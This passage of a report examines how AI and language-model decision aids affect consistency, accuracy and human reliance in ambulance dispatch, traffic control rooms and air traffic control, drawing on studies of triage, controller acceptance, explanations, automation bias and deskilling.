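Similarity to a manual is a weak measure of safety. "Close lane 1" and "close lane 4" are nearly the same text, but closing the wrong lane could block an ambulance. The test also ignored the order of the actions, so a plan's score would not drop if it sent a recovery crew into live traffic before closing the lane. The comparison favoured the version that used only a language model, because that version had access to the manual used to define the correct answers, while the optimiser had only past incidents.

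In the second test, the researchers measured consistency by changing details of an incident that should not affect the response and counting how often the recommendation stayed the same. The version with the optimiser was more consistent, so they consider it the better choice for motorway control rooms.

No operators took part in either test, so the results do not show whether operators would make more similar decisions with the system or whether they would notice its bad advice.

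### The same aim in Delft

Engineers in the Netherlands had worked on an aid to help operators react uniformly a quarter of a century earlier. Hegyi, De Schutter and colleagues (2001) wrote in *A fuzzy decision support system for traffic control centers* that operators' approaches to unusual congestion were "in general neither structured nor uniform". Like Cercola and colleagues, they did not measure how much operators differed.

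Their prototype covered a motorway near Amsterdam that splits into branches of 11 and 13 km and joins again. The operator entered the traffic demand and whether there was an incident on the shorter branch. The program ranked five options, which included doing nothing, closing both lanes of that branch, and combining a lane closure with a message to drivers.

To predict the effect of an option, the program averaged the results of similar simulated cases, giving more weight to the closest ones. Suppose demand is 3,500 vehicles an hour, and the case base has simulations at 3,000 and 5,000, with similarities of 0.75 and 0.25. If closing a lane caused 100 hours of total delay in the first simulation and 180 in the second, the prediction is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 180 = 120 hours. The program also showed how closely the current situation matched its cases, so that the operator could tell when a prediction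 was less reliable.

The Delft program judged options by their simulated effect on traffic, not by what operators had usually done. Its advice therefore depended on the quality of the simulation, and the prototype's case base held just ten simulated cases. Operators could also change how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel use and other goals. Two operators with different priorities would get different rankings, although anyone could see the reason for the difference.

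A larger network needs far more cases. *Decision support in dynamic traffic management* (Hoogendoorn, De Schutter and Schuurman, 2003) calculated that a case base for a network of only 25 stretches of road could need about 2 × 10²⁴ cases to cover every combination of traffic, incidents and responses. The researchers therefore divided the network into smaller linked parts and accepted approximate matches. Their predictions came close to those of the simulator that had supplied the cases, which shows that the approximation worked but not that the simulator matched real traffic. The Dutch transport ministry planned to start using the wider system, called BOSS, in one control centre at the end of 2003.

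The Italian graph has a similar problem. When each state contains more detail, fewer past incidents match it, and the penalty for rare actions affects the choice more. Cercola and colleagues suggest grouping similar states, which would give each action more examples but might merge incidents that need different responses.

### The same report, submitted ten times

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the Italian results are a poor guide to how consistent newer language models are. More recently, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested GPT-5.2 on telephone triage. They gave it written notes on 50 invented callers, ten times each, and asked it to rate the urgency of each case on a five-level scale. They compared four methods. In the first, the model relied on its own knowledge, and in the second it could also search the web. In the third, it read the relevant nursing guideline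 before deciding. In the fourth, it only answered the guideline's yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule picked the most urgent level with a "yes".

| | Average accuracy | Answer changed at least once | Right all ten times | Wrong all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.8% | 10 of 50 | 28 | 12 |
| Model with web search | 70.6% | 13 of 50 | 28 | 9 |
| Model reads the guideline | 91.8% | 6 of 50 | 43 | 1 |
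| Model answers questions, rule decides | 96.6% | 3 of 50 | 47 | 0 |

The model alone made about 17 errors per run, 12 of them on cases it got wrong every time. Most of its errors were therefore not occasion noise, and asking it again would not have revealed them. On a larger set of 566 cases, it gave too high a priority to 44%. A centre that relied on this model would make consistent decisions but send many ambulances unnecessarily.

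The model alone agreed with its own earlier answers with a kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.61 for the Norwegian nurses, who judged a different set of written cases twice. The model probably has less occasion noise than the nurses, but each of the 50 notes it judged contained the detail that decided the case, which makes it easier to answer consistently.

As in the Italian system, the most consistent method used the language model to read the note and a fixed procedure to decide. But its accuracy is partly due to the test cases, which the guidelines' publisher wrote to match particular guideline questions. The researchers' company works with that publisher. On two sets of cases from other sources, the method got only 41% and 58% right, though clinical experts judged many of those cases too brief to settle without a further question. The method treats anything the note leaves out as absent,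 which would be dangerous if a call-taker had not asked about it.

Engineers can reduce the variation between runs but may not be able to remove it. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word. Yet *GYROval* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because computers process requests in batches, and the batch slightly affects the arithmetic. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 texts were identical. Such software can cut the number of requests a computer handles by about a third, and commercial services do not guarantee identical answers. Differently worded texts might still all recommend the same ambulance, so a dispatch centre should count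 how often the decision changes.

### The same incident in different words

Callers and call-takers describe the same event in different ways. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote patients' descriptions to change or remove the person's gender, add emotional or colourful language, or make the writer sound unsure. Five language models and ten physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, or needed a test or referral.

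GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view in 91.7% of decisions on the original descriptions, slightly more often than the individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the descriptions were rewritten in colourful language. The rewriting may have changed some medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of rewriting, and the two least stable models fell by 13 and 14 points. The physicians' accuracy did not fall, but this comparison favours them because it excludes the cases where their majority decision changed.

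The physicians also disagreed with one another. Three of them judged each case, and the majority decision counted as correct. If the 90.5% comes from those same votes, they split two to one on about 28% of decisions, and two physicians picked at random would disagree on about 19%. GPT-4o's loss of 10 points means that at least 10% of its decisions changed. The study therefore does not show whether rewording a report changes the model's decision more often than switching physicians changes the human one.

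All five models are now old, and newer ones seem more consistent. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested how often models switched their choice between two options when the text was made more informal or altered in other superficial ways. A Llama model switched about 12% of its choices when the text used informal language, while the most robust model, from the GPT family, switched about 2% for any single kind of alteration. More recent or larger models tended to switch less often. These were not dispatch decisions, and the alterations left the facts unchanged, whereas a call-taker who leaves out an injured driver would mislead even a perfectly consistent model.

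### Different models, different caution

Changing the model can change the decision, just as changing the operator can. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, and separately for a recommendation. They used the two answers to work out how each model weighed a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral.

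If a missed emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the best rule is to refer whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + r). The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 17% if r is 5, and 9% if r is 10. Two models that estimate the same probability can therefore give different advice if their thresholds differ, as the Venice nurses' thresholds did.

GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all separated emergencies from other cases very well, with a c-index of at least 0.95. Without instructions about missed emergencies or wrong referrals, they caught between 94% and 100% of emergencies and wrongly referred between 12% and 28% of the other patients. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this gap to differences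 in caution rather than medical knowledge, although they could not test the service itself. A model's default caution also changed with the amount of reasoning the user requested.

Stating the value of r in the instructions moved most models in the right direction. GPT-5.4 followed the stated value closely, while Claude Fable 5 moved less than the instruction required. The evidence comes from variations on a limited set of written cases, and the main analysis included only 64 clear emergencies. Even so, the method would let an ambulance service choose its own threshold instead of accepting the model's default.

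A new version of the same model can shift the threshold again. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a test of essay marking, all five version updates changed how severely the model marked, and the direction varied even within one company's models. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of models' reviews of research papers, recommends rechecking any score threshold for each version. These checks would be frequent, since Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. A newer model can also be less consistent. In the hospital triage test *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models*, after the researchers improved the instructions, the older GPT-4-Turbo scored perfectly in all ten runs, while GPT-4o fell short in three.

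Staying with one model version helps but may not be enough. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concludes that a model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. It reports that a Claude model behaved differently some time after a first test in June, although its version had not changed. The model used extended reasoning in 59% of the June runs and in all the later ones.

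For a dispatch centre, a model update would be like replacing every operator overnight with staff who share a different threshold. Decisions within any week might be very consistent, but callers with the same complaint in March and April might get different responses. Comparing decisions made on the same day would not reveal this change.

### Language models and ambulance requests

Only two of the 18 dispatch studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed used a language model as the main tool. One of them, *Use of a large language model (LLM) for ambulance dispatch and triage* (Shekhar, Kimbrell and colleagues, 2024), sorted 392 real ambulance requests from a large American city into 98 groups of four. GPT-4o mini, with no special training, chose which patient in each group should come first, and experienced paramedics voted on the same groups.

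| | Groups | Model agreed with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Paramedics unanimous | 48 | 45 (93.8%) |
| Paramedics divided | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| All | 98 | 75 (76.5%) |

Choosing at random would give 25%. The model did well when one patient was clearly the most urgent, and less well when the paramedics disagreed, as they did in just over half of the groups. An individual paramedic would also differ from the panel's choice in some of those groups. Without knowing how often, we can't tell whether a typical paramedic would score above or below 76.5%.

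The study compared the model only with opinions, not with patient outcomes. Lee and colleagues have high concerns about its methods and how well it applies to real dispatch. The study also did not test whether paramedics would agree with one another more often after seeing the model's choice.

In the other study, *DispatchMAS* (2025), language models played both the caller and the dispatcher. Four physicians assessed 100 simulated calls. Lee and colleagues report that the dispatcher model contacted the right outside service in 94% of cases and gave appropriate advice in 91%. The design is useful for practice calls, because a simulated caller can present the same emergency to many trainees. It is much less useful as evidence about real calls, because a model playing a frightened caller may be more coherent than a real one.

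### Traffic control rooms

Language models have barely reached live traffic management. Li and colleagues found 127 reports of such systems in road and public transport operations:

| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| Design only | 3 |
| Demonstration without a measured comparison | 26 |
| Test on past data or in simulation | 97 |
| Limited live pilot | 1 |
| Documented routine use | 0 |

The live pilot tested Traffic-R1, a model that proposes timings for traffic lights. The model alternated weekly with manual control for six weeks, at ten junctions during weekday evening peaks. Experts approved its routine plans and supervised its changes during incidents. Its developers report an average queue of 31.3 with the model and 34.5 under manual control, a reduction of 9%, but do not give the unit. Each method had only about 15 evenings, and the developers did not check that traffic was equally heavy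 in both sets of weeks, so a few quiet evenings could have produced the difference.

Simulations show larger gains. Li and colleagues describe one in which a model that interprets camera images cut emergency vehicles' waiting time from 22.0 to 7.5 seconds but slowed ordinary traffic. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) uses a language model in a more limited role. The model reads an incident report, identifies the blocked lanes and adjusts a conventional signal controller, which still sets the lights. The paper reports shorter delays and queues.

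Researchers have also used language models to write incident response plans. They usually score these plans by their similarity to a reference plan, as in the Italian test. Li and colleagues point out that such a score does not measure whether crews would clear the road sooner.

### Emergency call centres

Call centres have adopted AI faster, mostly for non-emergency calls. An AI call-taker at Lake County 911 in Indiana handled more than 35,000 non-emergency calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that in October 2026, police in Boulder, Colorado, announced an assistant powered by the technology company Axon for their non-emergency line, to give dispatchers more time for urgent calls. Utah's Salt Lake Valley centre scheduled a similar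 service for 4 December 2026 and kept its 911 calls with trained dispatchers, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

The Indiana figure shows how many calls the system handled, but not how well it handled them. Some people ring a non-emergency line about something that turns out to be urgent. If one call in 1,000 were of this kind, the Indiana system would have received about 35 of them, and it would matter how many it passed to a person and how quickly. In Boulder, the extra time for dispatchers is an aim that has not yet been shown to be met. The department could test this by comparing how long 911 callers waited for an answer before and after the change.

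In New Orleans, AI software screens some calls about vehicle crashes for duplicates when no human call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). Many drivers may report the same crash, so this could free the line for other callers. But a later caller may be the first to see that someone is trapped, or may be reporting a second crash a few hundred metres away. The city would need to count how often the software mistook such calls for duplicates.

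These uses fit the views of the emergency staff in Carey's survey, who broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public safety workers. The uses also do little to reduce the differences between operators on serious calls, because a person still sets the priority.

Translation could affect those calls more directly. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) examines the early stages of a service that lets people text 911 and advertises translation in 55 languages. That number does not show how accurate the translation is in any of them. If the service translates "he can't breathe" correctly from Spanish but weakens it to "he is short of breath" from a less common language, two operators who follow the same protocol exactly could still send different help to patients in the same condition.

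## When operators follow or reject advice

An aid that gives every operator the same recommendation can bring their decisions closer together or push them further apart, depending on who follows it. Suppose an operator gives high priority to a share r of calls, the aid recommends it for a share m, and the operator adopts the aid's advice in a share a of cases, regardless of what each case involves. On the other calls, the operator decides as before. The operator's rate becomes:

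new rate = r + a(m − r)

Here are two invented pairs of operators:

| | Own rate (r) | Aid's rate (m) | Share adopted (a) | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Operator B | 40% | 30% | 0.5 | 35% |
| Operator C | 30% | 50% | 0.9 | 48% |
| Operator D | 30% | 50% | 0.1 | 32% |

The gap between A and B falls from 20 percentage points to 10. C and D, who had identical rates before the aid, are now 16 points apart because C adopts nearly all of its advice and D hardly any. Such a gap opens only if the aid's rate differs from the operators' own. If the aid had recommended high priority for 30% of calls, C and D would both have stayed at 30%. Uneven adoption is therefore riskier when a service buys an aid much more cautious than its staff.

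The formula covers only level noise, not disagreement about particular calls. If two operators judge the same calls and each independently adopts the advice on half of them, both adopt it on only a quarter. On the rest, at least one operator uses their own judgement, so the two can still disagree.

The share a is also smaller than compliance, because operators would often have made the recommended choice anyway. In the Swedish MADLAD trial, compliance was 80.9%, but dispatchers made the recommended choice 54.0% of the time without seeing the score. If they were equally likely to adopt the advice in every case, a was about 0.58.

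### Choosing which advice to reject

Operators can correct an aid's mistakes without becoming less consistent with one another, provided that they recognise the same mistakes. Suppose an aid recommends the wrong priority, high or low, on 10 of 100 calls, and two operators each reject its advice on ten. One rejects exactly the ten wrong recommendations and makes no errors. The other picks ten calls at random, which on average corrects one error and adds nine, leaving 18. Both have a compliance rate of 90%. Two operators as skilled as the first would agree on every call, while two who rejected advice at random would disagree on about 18.

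To tell the two apart, a centre has to know what operators would have decided without the aid. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of alerts about attacks on drones, records people's decisions before and after they see the advice. It then measures how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. A dispatch centre could use the same method with recorded calls.

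Evidence from other public services is mixed on how well people judge when to reject an algorithm's advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people usually judge this badly, and that their discretion can add new inconsistency. However, staff who screened calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have reduced the racial disparity that their risk tool would have produced. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that following the tool alone would have led to a 20% gap between Black and white children in how often reports were passed on for investigation, and that the staff's own judgement narrowed it to 9%. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also found smaller disparities when staff oversaw the algorithm. It found no evidence that the extra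 investigations that would have resulted from using the algorithm alone would have prevented more harm in the groups concerned.

Skill at overriding advice may also vary between operators. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. If the same is true of dispatchers, letting all of them override an aid would help some callers and harm others, depending on who answered.

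### Controllers shown their own solutions

In a simulator, researchers can record an air traffic controller's solution and later present it as a machine's. The European project MUFASA did this with 16 controllers at Shannon in Ireland, as Westin describes in *Strategic Conformance* (2017). In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft by changing headings or speeds. In the fourth week, they faced the same traffic, rotated and with renamed waypoints so that they would not recognise it. This time, a supposed decision aid proposed a solution, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it.

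Half of the proposals were the controller's own earlier solutions. The other half were colleagues' solutions that resolved the conflict differently, such as by turning the other aircraft. The controllers said afterwards they had not recognised their own solutions.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

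Both differences were statistically significant, but familiarity may not fully explain them. Westin notes that some solutions to each conflict were arguably better than others. If most controllers had found the better ones, proposals chosen to differ from theirs would more often have been worse, and controllers would have been right to reject them.

Controllers also accepted more advice in heavy traffic (74.6%) than in light traffic (57.0%). Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully. However, the heavy and light scenarios contained different conflicts, which could explain part of the difference. If workload affects acceptance, an aid could add to occasion noise. For example, an operator might follow a very cautious aid during the evening rush but rely on their own, less cautious judgement at night.

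### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible reasons for such rejections: controllers may be inconsistent, they may distrust machines, or the display may not make the advice clear enough. The participants were the 14 Swedish controllers and trainees who had each solved the same right-angle conflict four times.

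Inconsistency is the most plausible of the three explanations. When a Swedish participant solved the conflict twice, the two solutions differed about 32% of the time in whether the turned aircraft passed in front of the other or behind it. That figure was calculated from the counts of their choices, and the Irish controllers faced different conflicts. Still, it suggests that controllers often wouldn't choose the same solution three weeks later, so a 25% rejection rate is unsurprising.

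To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals, so the experiment could not show whether the source affected acceptance. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. Two participants also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so high compliance can make decisions more alike even when controllers are not persuaded.

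The nine trainees tried two displays. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed safe combinations of heading and speed. They found the second display easier to understand but accepted advice equally often with both. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that was far from significant.

### Personal, group and optimal advice

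The MAHALO project tested advice from an AI system instead of replays. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report results for 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each first solved 36 conflicts, made up of six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a system that detected conflicts and advised a turn, which they could accept or change. The system gave three kinds of advice:

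- personal advice, which followed patterns in that controller's own solutions
- group advice, from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions
- optimal advice, from a program that learned to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, without using controllers' solutions

Six attempts at each scenario were too few to train a network for each controller, so the researchers worked out the personal advice directly from the patterns. Each kind of advice came with three levels of explanation. The simplest was a line showing the new heading. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the third also gave, in words, how far apart the aircraft would pass.

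Personal advice did not always work best. The table shows how much controllers changed the advised closest distance between two aircraft in a conflict where their paths met at 68 degrees.

| Nautical miles | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the optimal advice aimed for | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| Average change to personal advice | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Average change to group advice | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| Average change to optimal advice | 0.54 | 2.02 |

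Italian controllers changed the optimal advice least and agreed with it most. Swedish controllers changed it most, although the differences between individual pairs of advice types were not significant in Sweden. The optimal advice itself differed greatly between the two countries. In Italy, the program aimed to keep the aircraft a little further apart than the required 5 nautical miles and gave its advice 20 seconds into the scenario. In Sweden, it aimed for about twice the required distance and gave its advice after more than a minute and a half, later than most of the personal advice. Swedish controllers may therefore have disliked the late timing or the wide detour rather than the lack of personalisation.

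Controllers' preferred distances also affected their responses. Westin and colleagues compared controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimal advice with those further from it. In one Italian comparison with the fullest explanation, the typical change was zero in the closer group and 2.57 nautical miles in the other. Eleven of about 84 such comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about four. In one of the 11, agreement was instead higher in the group further from the advice. The overall pattern is credible, but no single comparison is strong evidence.

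### Fitting advice to the operator or making operators alike

After MAHALO, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, recommended that future systems consider individual preferences, and suggested separation distance as a suitable setting to adjust. They also warned that a system that only copied controllers could perform worse than one that looked for better solutions.

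Personal advice would also preserve the stable differences between operators, which is a drawback for a centre that wants more consistent decisions. If the aid recommends high priority exactly as often as each operator already uses it, m equals r for everyone, and nobody's rate changes even if they all follow every recommendation. The advice might still reduce occasion noise by keeping operators to their usual choices. Westin and colleagues point out that a controller taking over a sector has to understand what the previous one was doing and why, which is harder if everyone's aid encourages a different style.

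When all operators get the same advice, those who most need to change may follow it least. Suppose one operator gives high priority to 35% of calls and another to 10%, while the aid recommends it for 40%. If both operators moved halfway towards the aid's rate, the gap between them would shrink from 25 points to 12.5. If the first moved 75% of the way because the advice suited them, and the second only 25%, the gap would still be about 21 points.

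Blended advice is a compromise between an operator's own habits and a common standard. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes an experiment by Guleria and colleagues in which controllers most liked advice close to their own habits and liked a balanced version almost as much. They were less willing to accept advice that simply minimised travel time. But advice halfway between an operator's own rate and a common one moves the operator only half as far each time, so operators would have to adopt it twice as often as common advice to become equally alike. In MUFASA, offering controllers their own solutions instead of colleagues' raised acceptance by only a third. Blending is therefore likely to make operators less alike than common advice would, unless they would almost completely ignore the aid without it.

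Westin and colleagues suggest starting with advice that matches each controller's style and gradually moving towards better solutions as trust grows. They did not test this, but it could work well with newcomers, who may not need much matching at first. Of the two controllers the survey describes, the more consistent one accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted a colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. Westin also warns that matching advice to a controller's style can increase trust regardless of how well the system performs.

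Group advice might avoid some of these problems, because it is the same for everyone but stays close to common practice. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that it does not improve acceptance or agreement, but the Swedish results are less clear. Controllers there agreed with group advice less than with optimal advice in the 68-degree conflict, but more in another where the aircraft met at 134 degrees. A newer European trial, JARVIS, also uses advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes eight experienced controllers working both with and without such advice. If the researchers compare the controllers' solutions with one another, the trial could show whether shared advice makes those solutions more similar. MUFASA and MAHALO reported how controllers responded to the advice,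 but not whether their final solutions became more similar.

### Explanations

In MAHALO, fuller explanations did not increase acceptance overall, and the trend was slightly downward. The text stated the distance the advice aimed for, so controllers who preferred a different distance could see the mismatch. Explanations can thus help people reject advice for a good reason, such as a missed aircraft, or just because they prefer another solution.

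An explanation can expose a weakness in a decision aid. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a British study in which controllers watched two programs direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon searches for the most efficient plans for a group of aircraft together. Both highlighted the aircraft they were taking into account, which let the controllers see that Hawk was being too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another that was only 12 knots slower. Falcon also displayed its plans, which the controllers found useful but harder to interpret.

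Procter and colleagues conclude that such displays help controllers decide whether to trust a program but do not guarantee that they will trust it. The controllers often judged the programs' work below professional standards, and they thought less of the programs when the same failure recurred. These preliminary findings come from comments the controllers made while watching, so they do not show whether the displays would improve controllers' decisions.

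Explanations also take time to read. For *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues showed 21 experienced and student controllers a system's proposed solution to a conflict alone, with a heat map of safe and unsafe routes, or as a storyboard of steps and alternatives. All 11 experienced controllers preferred the solution alone, mainly because it was simple and let them decide faster. The explanations did not seem to improve understanding much either. In difficult conflicts, participants rated their understanding of why the system had proposed its solution at 3.44 out of 5 with each of the three displays.

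Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, report a more favourable result for the heat map. Brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload with it than with the solution alone, and participants were more willing to use the system. Their participants match those of Hurter and colleagues in number, age and mix of men and women, so the two papers probably cover the same experiment. Yet Hurter and colleagues report that participants' wish to use the heat map in future averaged 2.23 out of 5, against 3.22 for the solution alone. Until this discrepancy is explained, the experiment is weak evidence that heat maps make controllers more willing to use an aid.

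Participants could study each display for up to a minute, much longer than an operator has in many emergencies. Even people who have time may not use it. In an online experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 2025), many participants spent little time on the explanations. Detailed explanations may be more useful away from live work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool for replaying a program's decisions step by step in training and review, and warns that so much detail would burden controllers during routine operations. However, Welsh critical care staff told Wilson and colleagues that they would want to see the intermediate steps behind any suggested dispatch.

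### Displayed confidence and timing

A confidence marker is quicker to read than an explanation, but people may ignore it, as the dispatchers in MADLAD mostly did. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, also found that the AI's confidence did little to predict whether people changed their answers. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes by 12%. If this applies to emergency calls, "caller reports blue lips" may help a dispatcher more than "80% confident", because the dispatcher can quickly check the symptom with the caller.

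The best time to give advice depends on what a centre wants from its operators. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving it before the operator has decided what to do. Controllers told Hurter and colleagues that a proposal unlike their own made them think twice or doubt their solution, which could slow them down and leave them behind events elsewhere in the sector. Early advice avoids this conflict and may make operators' decisions more alike, because they all start from the same suggestion. But operators may then not form a view of their own that would help them notice a mistake in the advice, which increases the risk of automation bias.

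Controllers also have views on the timing of automation. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) used expert workshops to establish when tasks should pass between controller and machine, and how far ahead the system should display planned actions. A dispatch centre could ask operators to enter a provisional priority before they see the aid's recommendation. This would suit less urgent calls, but not a suspected cardiac arrest.

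## New risks and the safeguards against them

A decision aid can reduce the total number of mistakes a centre makes while introducing new kinds. Operators working without an aid tend to make scattered errors, which a colleague may catch, whereas those who rely on the same aid may all misjudge the same calls.

### Shared errors

Two people sometimes judge the same emergency call, as when a clinician in England reviews the priority a call-taker set. Suppose each misses 10% of a certain kind of serious call. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of those calls (0.1 × 0.1). If both rely entirely on one aid that misses 10%, both miss 10%. The middle row below assumes that each person follows the aid on a random half of the calls and judges the rest alone.

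| | Each person misses | Both miss | The two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge alone | 10% | 1% | 82% |
| Each follows the aid half the time | 10% | 3.3% | 86.5% |
| Both always follow the aid | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Each person's accuracy is the same in all three rows. Agreement increases, but the second person becomes less useful as a check on the first. The same problem arises when a caller rings back and reaches another operator with the same aid, or when several centres buy the same product. An optimiser that learns from past practice can spread a bad habit in a similar way.

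Operators and decision aids can also make the same errors when the operators don't rely on the aid, because a misleading account misleads both. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers missed 22.5% of cardiac arrests and the software missed 15%. If those misses had been independent, both would have missed 3.4% of arrests. But Blomberg and colleagues also found that dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software had flagged. For their overall rate to be 77.5%, they must have recognised very few of the arrests that the software missed, which means both would have missed about 14% of all arrests. The true overlap is probably smaller, because the trial excluded some kinds of call and may have counted recognition differently in the two figures, but it still seems to be well above 3.4%.

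One safeguard is to have the second person set a priority before seeing the aid's advice. This keeps the aid from influencing both people, but a caller's mistake may still mislead them both. If the patient can wait, a reviewer can correct that mistake by ringing back and asking new questions. Neither of the randomised dispatch trials tested a second check of this kind.

### Following wrong advice

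Automation bias can lead an operator to accept a wrong recommendation or to miss an event because the aid gave no warning. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested the second error with students on a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants who had the aid responded 59% of the time. Participants without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time, although both groups could see accurate gauges.

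Air traffic controllers can also rely too much on an aid, although students may do so more than professionals. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in future air traffic management*, gave experienced controllers a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The tool improved their performance when it worked. When it failed to warn of one conflict, controllers were worse at detecting it than they were without the tool.

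The Swedish MADLAD trial makes it possible to estimate how often ambulance dispatchers followed wrong advice. Assume that every situation involved two patients. A random choice was right 55.7% of the time, which implies that the patients were equally ill in about 11 of every 100 situations, where any choice counted as correct. The score was right in 72.2%, so it ranked the sicker patient first in about 61 of the other 89 situations and the less ill one first in 28. If the score was equally good in both arms, and dispatchers followed it in ties as often as they did overall, the published totals imply:

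| Dispatcher chose the score's first-ranked patient | Situations per 100 | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| When that patient was the sicker one | 61 | 59% | 83% |
| When the other patient was sicker | 28 | 44% | 77% |
| When both were equally ill | 11 | 54% | 81% |

When the score was hidden, for example, dispatchers made about 36 correct choices in the first row, 16 in the second and 11 in the third, consistent with the trial's 62.5%.

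Showing dispatchers the score raised their agreement with its wrong recommendations by about 33 percentage points and with its right ones by about 24, so they were poor at telling the two apart. The score still helped on balance because it was right more often than wrong. For every 100 situations, it was right in 61 and wrong in 28, so showing it corrected about 15 choices (24% of 61) and introduced about 9 errors (33% of 28), a net gain of about 6 correct choices. These figures are rough because some situations involved three patients and the overall gain in accuracy was uncertain.

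The Copenhagen trial could not test whether dispatchers relaxed when no alert appeared, because it randomised only calls that the software had flagged. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, by Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, reports that dispatchers there missed about 25% of arrests in 2014. During the trial, they missed 22.5%. This indirect evidence makes a large increase in misses unlikely, but dispatchers saw only half of the alerts, and better training could have hidden a small increase.

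Lee and colleagues recommend training operators to resist automation bias and designing displays that explain the advice or show its uncertainty. The Copenhagen software gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not tell whether an alert had come from "blue lips" or from a misheard word. But MADLAD's dispatchers largely ignored its confidence colours, and fuller explanations did not make air traffic controllers accept more advice. Training may work better if it includes calls on which the aid is wrong, so that operators learn to recognise its mistakes.

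### Loss of skill

An operator who leaves a task to an aid gets less practice at it and may lose skill. Evidence of this comes from doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI for some examinations in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised and the patients differed between the two periods, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

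The effect on dispatchers' skills would depend on how much of the task the aid takes over. Copenhagen's dispatchers handled nearly all their calls without an alert, but a tool that suggested a priority on every call would leave far less unaided practice. Skill at handling rare emergencies, such as cardiac arrests, would be the hardest to maintain.

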